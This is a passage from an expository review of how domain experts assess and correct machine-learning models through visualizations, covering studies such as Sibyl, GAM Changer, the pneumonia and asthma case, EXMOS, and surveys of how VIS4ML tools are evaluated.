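A screener judges one prediction at a time, but someone also has to decide whether to use the model at all, often from a slide of accuracy figures. Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six subject-matter experts at a large pharmaceutical company for *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), asking how they present and assess models that predict a quantity. The experts worked in areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance.

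The typical data scientist brought up performance metrics 11 times in an interview, and the typical expert three or four times. The experts wanted to know where a score came from and what counted as a good one. Nobody noticed that the two groups used words such as "value" differently. The experts meant what a model was worth to their work, and the data scientists meant a number. One data scientist kept definitions on spare slides in case someone asked. But an expert said that listeners are often "too embarrassed to say, I don't get what you're talking about", so the slides may not help much.

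Suh and colleagues turned the interviews into nine guidelines. For charts, they advise writing the main point on the chart itself, comparing the model with current practice and with a crude alternative, and showing how individual cases add up to an overall metric. Presenters should also describe the data and what they did to it, point out the strangest errors and suggest a likely reason for each, and say openly where the model is weak. To make questions easier, they should start slowly, send definitions in advance, and work through a realistic use of the model. At the bank, the engineer would compare the new model with the current lending rules, then go through one pensioner's refusal before mentioning recall.

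About six months later, four of the six experts returned for a trial. Each saw two presentations that proposed replacing an old model with a new one. The first, about predicting cars' fuel economy, used a plain table of metrics. The second, about house prices, followed the guidelines. The experts then rated from 1 to 7 how much each addition helped them interpret the model's performance. A heatmap of errors across groups of houses scored 7.0, examples of the new model doing worse than the old one scored 6.75, and an invitation to ask questions scored 5.5. A chart of every error in order of size scored only 2.75, because it looked nearly the same for both models and nobody could tell what to conclude from it.

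Four people's ratings are weak evidence, particularly as everyone saw the plain version first and knew that the second contained extra material. A more important limitation for judging a model is that the new model was better overall in both presentations, so the trial couldn't show whether the guidelines would help an expert reject a bad one. The company has begun to adopt the guidelines, and Suh and colleagues report that experts there now ask more questions.

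### What pathologists wanted to know first

Doctors seem to want similar information before they see any predictions. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limits, what its designers had optimised it for, and what they called its point of view. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, when it helps to know the colleague's standards and how they differ from their own.

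*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team wrote pathologists an introduction to an AI model. The pathologists wanted to know how the model handled particular kinds of difficult tissue, but the team couldn't tell them because nobody had labelled the images that way. Labelling them was expensive, and the team did it only later, when the model had stopped improving and they wanted to find out why.

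The pathologists couldn't use the figures the team did have. An accuracy figure compares the model with the correct grade, which a pathologist looking at a slide doesn't know yet. The pathologist has only a first impression, so the useful question was "If I think this is grade 2, how likely am I to be grading too high, and how likely is the model to be?" The team compared the model's errors with those of general pathologists and, based on the result, advised that a pathologist hesitating between grades 1 and 2 should consider the model's suggestion carefully if it was grade 1.

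Twenty pathologists then used the model in a trial, and 17 answered questions about the introduction afterwards. The nine who recalled the advice graded 78% of cases correctly with the model's help, against 72% for the other eight. Without its help, the two groups scored about the same, at 71% and 69%. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and don't claim that the advice caused the difference. People who remember instructions may use any tool more carefully. The comparison is still better evidence than a helpfulness rating, because it measures whether the grades were correct.

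The advice also greatly simplifies the model, telling the pathologist when to pay attention to it but leaving out nearly everything else. A pathologist could follow the advice successfully without being able to judge whether it was sound.

### Do readable views inform people or persuade them?

A view that is easy to read may make people accept a model without helping them judge it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 physicians and surgeons made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP. Acceptance is good only if the advice is right. The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so the clinicians may have understood the system better or just found it more convincing.

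The Sibyl study gives more reason to worry. Zytek and colleagues also tested the tool on 12 data and social scientists who had never worked in child welfare, and who found Case-Specific Details helpful in 90.7% of their analyses, almost exactly the same rate as the screeners. So a high rating can't show that someone used the view to check the model against knowledge of child welfare. The scientists also reported that the score had affected their decision a lot or a great deal in 46.4% of cases, against 15.6% for screeners. One wrote that they had no idea what was going on in a case, "so completely defer to the model here". Even among the screeners, the most common reason for trusting the score was that it agreed with what they already thought.

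Experience probably gives some protection against misleading explanations. A 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin conditions, described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, gave people several kinds of explanation. DHInsights reports that trained clinicians in the experiment were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. But not all users are experienced. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), several social service practitioners who helped to design an AI tool for case notes feared that junior staff would use poor output without recognising it.

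Experts can only question a model's factors if they can understand them. One Sibyl user noticed that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The model may have learned that the agency often lacks these dates for families it has had little contact with. A domain expert ought to question an oddity like this, but probably no one would if the row were labelled "M_miss_DOB". Other screeners objected that the model had ignored a key fact, or that it gave too little weight to young children being left alone. These complaints are specific enough for an engineer to investigate, unlike "we don't trust the score".

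This reply is right about wording, but it doesn't justify leaving factors out. The complaint about birth dates was possible because the factor was both written in plain English and still on the list. A designer who wanted every factor to make sense to screeners might have removed it, and the explanation would then have looked more sensible even though the model was the same.

Zytek and colleagues describe a related tension between an explanation's accuracy, or how well it holds for other real-world cases, and its fidelity, or how well it describes the model. They concluded that screeners mostly wanted accuracy because they were interested in the child. That preference makes sense for deciding a case, but fidelity matters more for judging a model, because an explanation that sticks to what is true of families in general will look most reassuring where the model has learned something false.

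One way to get both is to show a summary first and the details on request. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three kinds of explanation for one heart patient's risk. Most preferred SHAP for its graphics. They also liked counterfactual explanations because these suggested actions, though Haas and colleagues warn against reading them as treatment advice. No method met every need, and the researchers recommend a quick overview with optional detail. In the referral example, clicking on "referred by a school, +0.13" would show the three columns and the rule about neighbours. A supervisor reviewing the model could use these details, even if screeners with ten minutes for a case might never open them.

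A model needs less translation if its inputs already mean something to experts. In *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025), experts used visual analytics to restructure the raw data into such inputs before training. The paper reports that this made models of COVID-19 cases and ship movements match the experts' reasoning better. However, a model restricted to inputs people find meaningful may predict less well, and may miss real patterns that nobody expected.

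Recent studies still mostly measure which display clinicians prefer. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared three methods with ten clinicians, and *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026) found that a SHAP heatmap that also showed changes over time was most useful for decisions about putting patients on a ventilator. Even this much consultation is unusual. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half didn't evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

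Zytek and colleagues note that people can use explanations to correct errors in a model's logic, but they saw no sign that the Sibyl screeners tried to, even though the screeners could read the explanations. When screeners thought a child's score was wrong, they tended to disregard it and decide the case themselves.

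## Can domain experts correct a model through a shared view?

A screener who overrides a wrong risk score corrects one case, but the model will make the same mistake about similar families. Fixing the fault requires changing the model or the data it learns from. Most published visualization tools let users do some form of this, but they are designed mainly for engineers.

### A model made of curves

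Editing a model by hand is practical only if a person can tell which part to edit. A **generalized additive model** makes this fairly easy. It has a separate curve for each input, takes one number from each curve, and adds the numbers up:

logit(*p*) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + ... + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Here *p* is the probability of some outcome, such as a patient's death. The *x*'s are inputs such as age, the *f*'s are their curves, and *b*₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula uses it because a sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The model converts a total *s* back into a probability with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

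An additive model sums curves that each depend on only one input, so each curve fits on an ordinary chart, with the input on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the total on the vertical axis. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying genetic sequences, includes an additive model with ten curves, so ten charts show the whole model without a separate explanation. Raising one curve by 0.3 raises the total by exactly 0.3 and leaves the other curves unchanged.

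Many additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs, which designers draw as heat maps. These terms can make the model more accurate, but anyone who wants to change the effect of an input such as age has to look for it in several charts. The charts also help only if the reader understands the inputs.

### Why asthma looked safe

The best-known case for editing a model comes from a mid-1990s research project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project's goal was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of its programs produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

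The rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death matched the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model's predictions were meant to help decide who got a hospital bed. Hospitals following this rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

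An invented patient shows what an edit does.

| | Model as trained | Asthma term set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Asthma | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Predicted risk of death | 15% | 23% |

If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 20%, this patient would be sent home under the original model but admitted under the edited one. With asthma set to zero, the edited model treats it as neither better nor worse than average, not as harmless, because engineers normally shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A doctor might argue for +0.3, which would put the risk at 29%. The right number can't be determined from the records, because they contain little information about asthmatic patients who didn't get intensive care.

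Whether the original curve is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In a lecture, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana called the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who can reasonably want to know how many patients will die given their usual care. Doctors deciding on that care need a different model. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem. The test patients come from the same hospitals and had the same care, so the model scores better for having learned that asthma predicts a lower risk of death.

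The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for a much simpler method, logistic regression, on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, but they had no good way to find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women also got prompt treatment, for example, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home too.

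Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It learned the asthma pattern again, and its charts showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The original researchers had not noticed these two patterns. The model also ranked patients slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with, so in this case being able to read and edit the model did not reduce accuracy.

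### GAM Changer

Editing such a model used to require writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool in which the user selects part of a curve by drawing a box around it. The user can then drag the selection up or down, or choose from four other main options.

| Operation | Effect on the selected part of the curve | Example from the medical models |
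| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpolate | Replaces it with a straight line between its ends | Smoothing a sudden jump in pneumonia risk in the late eighties |
| Make monotonic | Makes it only rise or only fall, with as little change as possible | Removing small dips in sepsis risk at very high fevers |
| Align | Flattens it to the level of one end, or to the average | Giving patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones |
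| Delete | Sets it to zero | Removing the effect of asthma |

After each edit, the tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and confusion matrix. The user can see these results for all patients, for those the edit affects, or for a group such as women. Another panel shows how the affected patients differ from everyone else. The tool saves each edit with the time and a note on the reason, and the user can go back to any earlier version. Before saving the finished model, the user must review and confirm every edit.

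A physician on the research team used GAM Changer to edit a model for deciding which children should get treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician shared a screen with three other researchers and discussed each change with them. One chart showed the risk dipping slightly between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether medicine brought these children's fevers down, which would make the dip a product of past treatment, like the asthma pattern. The physician flattened the dip because the lower scores might make doctors think these children were healthier than they were. The physician also removed several small dips at higher fevers, worried that a child might die by "falling into one of those dips".

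The physician also used clinical knowledge to decide how much of a curve to change. The risk should rise as a child breathes faster, and a straight line would have guaranteed that. But the original curve had a flat stretch at moderately fast breathing, which is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't have sepsis, so the physician chose the monotonic tool, which kept most of that stretch. An engineer working alone might well have picked the straight line because it looked tidier.

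A machine-learning researcher operated the tool to edit the pneumonia model while a physician and two others discussed the edits. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, possibly because there were so few of them. The team raised the risk curve for this age group, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. But the display for the affected patients showed that there were just 28 of them, disproportionately women, and that the model now wrongly predicted death for two more.

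These sessions are good evidence that a doctor and an engineer can find and change a suspicious curve together, but poor evidence that the edits improved the models. The accuracy display used 5,000 patients from the training data, so it couldn't show how the model would do with new patients. The physicians also belonged to the team that built the tool. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it there, but had no results yet.

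They also gave the tool to seven outside data scientists, who each spent about an hour on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top score for being enjoyable to use. All had seen curves in their own work that made no sense, and most already fixed them in clumsier ways, such as dropping an input or retraining with different settings until the curve looked right. Two said they had to remove such patterns because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and an explanation based on a strange curve would seem strange too.

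### When the edit lowers accuracy

An expert's edit can be sensible and still make the model perform worse. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) used an additive model to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model had learned that very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, although waterlogged soil gives way more easily. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and two of them had slid. The researchers replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance from a river with ones that agreed better with physics. They also had to change parts of the heat maps for pairs of these inputs that had similar faults.

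After the edits, accuracy on sites the model had not trained on fell from 80% to 75%. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 others wrong, mostly by adding false alarms. One site was close to a river and shook hard but didn't slide. The original model classified it correctly on grounds that contradict physics. The edited model, whose logic was closer to an engineer's, wrongly predicted a slide. Hsiao and colleagues consider the edited model more trustworthy, and they suggest that the outcome at such sites may depend on a factor missing from the data, such as soil type.

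This argument is weaker than the one about asthma. The doctors could explain why the records would mislead a hospital, because the hospital would use the model to decide who got the care that had kept the asthma patients alive. Predicting a landslip doesn't affect whether the ground slips, and the edited model was worse at predicting landslips. It might do better in another earthquake on different soil, but the study didn't test that.

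### Changing the training data

Some faults can't be fixed by redrawing a curve. The bank's model refuses pensioners because they receive no salary. If the officer raised the salary curve at zero, the model would also treat unemployed applicants more generously, because they receive no salary either. The bank needs to add pension income as an input and retrain the model. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest a similar repair for asthma. If the data recorded whether a patient had recently seen a lung specialist, the retrained model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk.

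Removing a suspicious input before training can make a fault harder to find. If an engineer drops asthma, for example, related inputs such as wheezing may take over part of its effect. Caruana therefore advises keeping suspicious inputs during training and editing their curves afterwards.

*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes a tool that lets healthcare workers change a diabetes model's training data without writing code. Three studies tested it, with 174 participants in all. The data covered women from the Pima, a Native American people, and had eight inputs, such as glucose level, body mass index and age. The data also had obvious faults, including many zeros.

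Participants could change the data manually by dropping an input or setting limits on its values, for example to leave out patients over 80. They could also choose from a list of problems, such as extreme values or too few diabetic patients, and have the software correct them. The system then retrained the model and updated its charts. Participants could not add inputs, so the tool would not have helped the bank's officer with pensions. *BEAMES* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2019), an older system for predicting quantities such as house prices, lets users add inputs and mark particular cases as more important to get right. Its designers demonstrated it with a worked use case.

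*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) reports the first two studies. In one, 70 nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from 80%. One group saw charts of the data, including how each input's values were spread and a score for data quality. Another saw the model's main decision rules and a ranking of risk factors. The third saw everything, and 89% of its members improved the model. The paper gives figures of 59% for the group that saw the data and 40% for the group that saw the rules, but these fit the group sizes only if they are swapped. Either way, the difference in accuracy between those two groups wasn't statistically significant.

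Seeing everything didn't measurably improve understanding, as the three groups scored about the same on questions about how the system worked. They also reported similar trust in it. The other study, which interviewed 30 more healthcare workers, suggests how people can improve a model without understanding it. After making changes, one said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". About half the interviewees said the charts of the data helped them understand what their changes had done. One looked at the zeros and concluded that the system, not the patients, was probably at fault.

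In the last study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), 74 healthcare workers saw both kinds of explanation, but each could change the data either manually or through automatic corrections, not both. In the manual group, 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% in the automatic group. Participants' understanding rose significantly only in the manual group, but the difference between the two groups' gains was not significant. Trust hardly changed in either group.

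The accuracy results are less impressive than they sound. Participants in the study of 70 people were trying to raise the model's score on its test data, and they could see that score after every attempt and keep their best one. The full dataset had only 768 patients. If a fifth of them were in the test data, one extra correct prediction would have raised accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points and counted as an improvement. Someone making ten arbitrary changes would have a fair chance of achieving that. The comparison between manual and automatic changes is more informative, because the two groups retrained the model about equally often. But neither experiment tested the changed models on a further set of patients or included a group that worked without explanations.

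### Keeping experts' own mistakes out

One of the data scientists said of GAM Changer that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Even careful people will disagree about what to add. The loan model in that study rated applicants with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay than those with a little more. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because the model shouldn't "punish people with no debt". Another kept the overall trend but smoothed out its small bumps, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. Part of this disagreement is about what a lender ought to do, which more data wouldn't resolve.

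Experts can also be wrong. *Orbit* (2024) discusses the "local decision pitfall", in which people generalise too much from one case. A risk officer who has just read about one unfairly refused widow might relax the rules for every widow. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) warns about a subtler mistake, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor sees a jump in risk at age 86 on a chart and then tells the system that risk rises at that age. If the system treats this as independent medical knowledge, it becomes more confident in a pattern that may be due to chance.

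The usual protection against harmful edits is a held-out test, on cases that neither the model nor the person editing it has seen. Such a test would catch many of them, and it clearly showed a problem with the earthquake model. It can't show whether the asthma edit is right, because a good correction would look like a mistake when tested on held-out patients from the same hospitals. Better evidence would come from tracking patients' outcomes once the model is in use. Until then, the case for the edit rests on the doctor's reasoning, so somebody should write it down.

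One data scientist thought GAM Changer's edit history would help with the documents their company prepares for auditors. In interviews about a diabetes model, three people asked for a similar history and a way to undo changes. An edit history makes a bad edit easier to trace and reverse, but only after someone notices the harm.

A second person could stop a bad edit before it affects anyone. Four of the 30 interviewees suggested working in groups or having colleagues approve changes. One proposed letting any staff member suggest a change, which a group of senior nurses and doctors would try out and then accept or decline. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend this kind of review, and in their 2025 paper they also recommend involving AI specialists. None of their studies tested it, and GAM Changer lets people confirm their own edits. The choice of reviewer probably matters a lot. Another physician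 with the same training may share the editor's mistaken belief, whereas a statistician would at least ask how much anyone can conclude from 28 patients.

### What carries over to neural networks

Redrawing curves doesn't work for a large neural network, though small neural networks can produce the curves of an additive model. A large network combines its inputs repeatedly, so no single part of it contains the effect of asthma. Its inputs may also be pixels or fragments of text, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless to a radiologist.

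Explanations can still reveal a suspicious pattern in a model that has no curve for experts to correct. Hsiao and colleagues applied SHAP to two other complex models of the earthquake, neither of them a neural network, and found that strong shaking often counted as evidence against sliding. Weld and Bansal point out that an explanation of this kind always differs from how the system works, so changing the explanation would not change the model. Researchers have edited some models directly, for example by altering individual neurons to change the style of a translation, but Wang and colleagues warned in 2022 that such edits can target only a small part of a model's behaviour and probably have unknown effects elsewhere.

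Changing the training data works in principle for any model, because no one has to look inside it. The diabetes studies used models made of many decision trees, which are also hard to read, but those models learned from a few hundred rows of a table and retrained within a short session. A large network may learn from millions of images or documents, too many for a doctor to sort through with sliders. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data.

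Other researchers have looked for forms of correction better suited to images. *Clarify* (2024) presents a system that improves a model using non-experts' descriptions, in ordinary language, of its misconceptions. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024), people could direct an image classifier to particular parts of a picture. When the classifier was wrong and redirecting it did not change its answer, they recognized the error only 52.55% of the time, little better than chance.

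Held-out tests, logs and second reviewers work the same way for any model. Teams correcting a neural network have to rely more on the tests, because the network has no per-feature curves they can inspect to confirm that a correction changed nothing else.

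## How well have these systems been tested?

Symphony helped one participant find duplicate icons, and GAM Changer helped a physician remove a dangerous dip from a risk curve. These examples show that a tool can help one person on one occasion. Two surveys of VIS4ML research reach very different conclusions about what the field as a whole can show.

### Fifty-two papers, read closely

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), Subramonyam and Hullman checked whether VIS4ML papers support their claims with evidence. They started with 414 papers, 259 from an earlier survey of the years 2010 to 2020 and 155 from a keyword search of 2020 to 2022. They kept the 76 that presented an interactive visualization for analysing a model, explained how using it could change the model or its data, stated design goals and included some kind of evaluation. They read 52 of these, spending two to three hours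 on each.

All 52 papers used case studies, a broad category that includes walk-throughs with an imagined user. About two-thirds also collected users' opinions, but only eight measured users' performance, for instance by timing them or scoring their answers on set tasks. None evaluated collaborative data analysis, in which people use a tool together, so the sample contains no evidence on whether a shared view helps people work together. Such studies exist outside the sample, including one of pairs working in augmented reality.

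Domain experts were also scarce. In half of the papers, ML experts helped work out what the tool should do, but only five papers included both ML experts and domain experts as study participants. In three papers, the experts were the authors. Many papers demonstrated their tools on standard image collections, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. Recognising digits takes no specialist knowledge, so a demonstration on MNIST can't show whether a tool makes good use of what a doctor or loan officer knows.

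Subramonyam and Hullman also traced what happened after somebody used a tool and noticed something.

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 52) |
| --- | --- |
| An action that followed, whether real or hypothetical | 42 |
| An action that somebody really took | 27 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its development | 19 |
| An action taken by an expert, not only by the authors | 15 |

The reported effects were mostly changes in accuracy. The other 33 papers gave no concrete evidence that using the tool had improved a model. They usually relied on the expert's judgement that a discovery was useful, often quoting the expert's comments while using the tool. A few argued that a discovery was valid because earlier research had found the same thing. That is some evidence that the tool's charts are accurate, but it also means the authors knew what to look for.

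### 184 systems, counted

Xing and colleagues coded far more papers and were much more positive. The 184 systems they covered were mostly for developing models. For 60.3% of the systems, the papers reported concrete actions that users took through the tool, and for 15.2% they reported none. In the 118 papers where users steered a model's development, they most often adjusted hyperparameters (39 cases), which are settings such as the learning rate that an engineer chooses before training. The next most common action was changing the model's inputs (28 cases).

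Xing and colleagues roughly estimate in their survey that the share of systems designed only for developing models, rather than using them, fell from about 80% in 2016–18 to about 50% in 2022–25. This is partly because newer systems let people steer a finished language model by rewriting the instructions they give it. They conclude that the survey provides "unequivocal evidence showing the merits" of visual analytics in machine learning.

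They also argue on theoretical grounds that an engineer who has both charts and statistics should make better choices. A statistic such as accuracy reduces thousands of predictions to one number, which is little help in deciding what to change. A chart takes about as long to read but keeps more of the information. This is a plausible reason to expect charts to help, but it doesn't show that they did, and the survey didn't compare the choices of people with and without them.

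### Why the verdicts differ

The two surveys differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. More than half of the papers in each survey report real actions. The share is 52% in the smaller sample and 72.8% in the larger one, counting actions that users took outside the tool. The dates may explain some of that gap, since Xing and colleagues found that actions had become more common in recent years.

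Xing and colleagues treat a person's action as a sign that their knowledge has entered the model. They coded 24 features of each paper, such as the type of model, the charts and the kind of action. They did not code whether the model improved or how the tool was evaluated, both of which Subramonyam and Hullman looked for.

An action can make a model worse. The edits to the earthquake model had good physical reasons but lowered its accuracy on new sites. A survey that counts actions would count those edits like any others. Even when accuracy rises, the tool may not be the cause. An engineer who adjusts the learning rate after looking at a chart might have tried the same value anyway, and so might an automated search through settings.

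A few successes in a case study can be weak evidence that a tool helps. Suppose three engineers try a new tool, and all three find the fault in a model. If 80% of engineers would have found that fault with their usual methods, the chance of three successes with a useless tool is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Subramonyam and Hullman describe this kind of case study as an existence proof. It shows that the tool was useful at least once. Showing that the tool improves models on average would require many more cases and a comparison with what experts do without it. They also compare the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Papers typically present one to three examples, and the experts who judge a tool are often people who advised on its design. Authors rarely say how long they searched for examples that worked.

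Neither selection of papers is neutral. Subramonyam and Hullman left out papers focused on trust, fairness and the use of finished models, so their counts provide almost no evidence about a risk officer watching live decisions. They also divided the papers between them, so most were coded by only one person. Xing and colleagues had two people independently code 41 papers, with 94% agreement. Their counts are probably more reliable, but they address a less useful question.

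Xing and colleagues took papers from only one conference. They excluded papers without human interaction in the machine-learning process, which raises the share that report actions. They also excluded empirical studies without a concrete system, and papers that applied visual analytics to a problem in another field, where domain experts are most likely to appear. Both surveys depend on what researchers chose to publish, and researchers are less likely to write about a tool that didn't help anyone.

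In the larger survey, Xing and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether a system that only explains a model leads to better results, since users may act on the explanation elsewhere, hours or days later. Systems that let users act immediately avoid this delay, but researchers still have to find out whether the action helped.

Experiments are rare across visual analytics, not just in work on machine learning. *Complex Cognition* (Zhang, 2026) examined 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021. About 48% used case studies, 32% used interviews and fewer than 7% used experiments. Preliminary results for later years look similar. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) looked at 30 papers from the 2021 IEEE VIS conference. In 22 of them, researchers observed people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants. Only three papers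 included a controlled experiment, with an average of 18 participants.

### The case for case studies

Many of these projects are design studies. *Design Study Methodology* (Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner, 2012) defines a design study as a project in which researchers analyse a real problem faced by domain experts, build a visualization system to help solve it, check the design and reflect on what they learned. In *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study* (2019), Meyer and Dykes argue that it is a mistake to judge such work by the standards of a laboratory experiment.

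Their main reason is that nobody fully understands the problem at the start, and people come to understand it by trying to solve it. In *Collaborating across Domains and Roles*, visualization researchers interviewed by Xing, Ortoleva and colleagues described domain experts who asked, "We don't know what's possible, can you show us some options?" In the child-welfare project, the screeners' reactions to early drafts similarly shaped the final tool. If its researchers had started with a randomised trial of the first draft, they would have spent money measuring a tool they were about to change.

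A design study also depends on who takes part, so another team could not repeat it exactly. Meyer and Dykes therefore propose six other criteria. Researchers should draw on existing knowledge, examine their own influence on the project, gather plenty of detail from varied points of view, and be open about their evidence and how they reached their conclusions. Their interpretations should be plausible and mean something to other researchers.

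A tool built with a few experts is a reasonable first result. Five people can be enough to discover that a chart is confusing or that a team needs a feature nobody had thought of, and a large experiment might never reveal why. The child-welfare study involved only one county, but that is not a good reason to dismiss it.

But the defence covers only modest claims, and Meyer and Dykes themselves want researchers to make claims that are "explicit and appropriately scoped". A case study can show that six engineers used a tool to find mislabelled images, but even many design studies together can't establish that visual analytics improves models, because each team picked its own examples and none shows what would have happened without the tool. Subramonyam and Hullman found papers that cited the "great success" of earlier tools as if it were settled. The word "unequivocal" is also too strong, even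 for a claim based on 184 systems.

Better reporting would help and would take little extra work. Subramonyam and Hullman suggest that papers report how long users took to learn a tool, where they got confused or failed, how the model performed before and after their changes, and how much effort went into finding the examples in the paper. Readers could then distinguish a tool that helped in the first hour from one that produced a single good example after a month of searching. Subramonyam and Hullman describe these suggestions as tentative, since nobody has tested whether they work.

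### Are experiments too difficult?

Researchers have practical reasons for avoiding experiments. Those whom Wu and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to find a fair alternative to compare a new system with, there were few standard tasks, and they could not rerun many older systems because nobody had released the code. Zhang adds that people do the same analysis in different ways. When comparing several models, one person may go through them one at a time, while another starts with a particular feature of the data. Requiring everyone to use the same method may leave some people working in an unfamiliar way, but letting them choose makes the results harder to interpret.

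This last difficulty seems smaller than Zhang suggests. If researchers assign people to tools at random and score only the final result, such as whether they found the fault, people can take any route they like. Differences between them make the results noisier, so the experiment needs more participants, but they don't systematically favour either tool. The experiment won't show which part of the tool helped, but interviews and observation are useful for that.

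Researchers can also test one part of a system at a time. *SetMLVis*, a system for comparing models that detect objects in images, includes charts showing how the models' detections overlap. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes an experiment comparing it with FiftyOne, a widely used open-source tool and a much stronger baseline than a raw log file. The researchers limited the comparison to the image views and sliders, which were similar in both tools, and the overlap charts, which only *SetMLVis* had. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in performance to the charts.

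### A test that could settle the question

The bank needs to know whether a shared view helps an officer and an engineer find and fix faults they would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers could recruit pairs from several lenders, each with a working credit-risk officer and an engineer, excluding anyone who had helped design the tool. They would randomly assign half the pairs to use the shared view and the other half to use a good ordinary report with the model's main metrics, results by age group and some individual cases.

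Both groups would have the same underlying data, the same amount of time and some training. Since everyone would work in pairs, the researchers could not mistake the benefit of talking to a colleague for a benefit of the charts. To measure how much the conversation helped, they could add officers and engineers who worked alone.

Each pair would review several models, some with faults planted by the researchers. Someone with no stake in the tool should choose the faults, because its designers would tend to think of ones that their charts reveal. Spotting some faults should require the officer's knowledge, such as pensions that don't count as salary. Others should be easier for an engineer to spot, such as copies of training cases in the test data. A few models should have no planted fault, because otherwise a display that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success.

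The researchers would count the faults each pair found and the false alarms it raised. They would then test any corrected model on loans that neither the pair nor the model had seen. It would still be worth asking participants whether they liked the tool, but the researchers wouldn't base the result on those answers.

Such a test would have to be much larger than usual. Suppose pairs with the ordinary report find a particular fault 50% of the time, and the shared view raises this to 70%. Researchers would need roughly 90 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level. Giving each pair several faults to find would reduce the number somewhat. With 18 participants split into two groups of nine, eight successes against three would barely be statistically significant, so an experiment that small could easily miss a useful tool.

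Planted faults also have a weakness because participants know they are looking for something, while in daily work nobody tells the officer that this month's model has a problem. The researchers therefore need to study the tool in daily use, but they can't ethically let a deliberately faulty model judge real applicants. Instead, lenders could randomly assign whole branches to monitor a normal live model for a year through either the shared view or the usual monthly report. Assigning branches would work better than assigning individuals because colleagues in the same office would discuss what they had seen.

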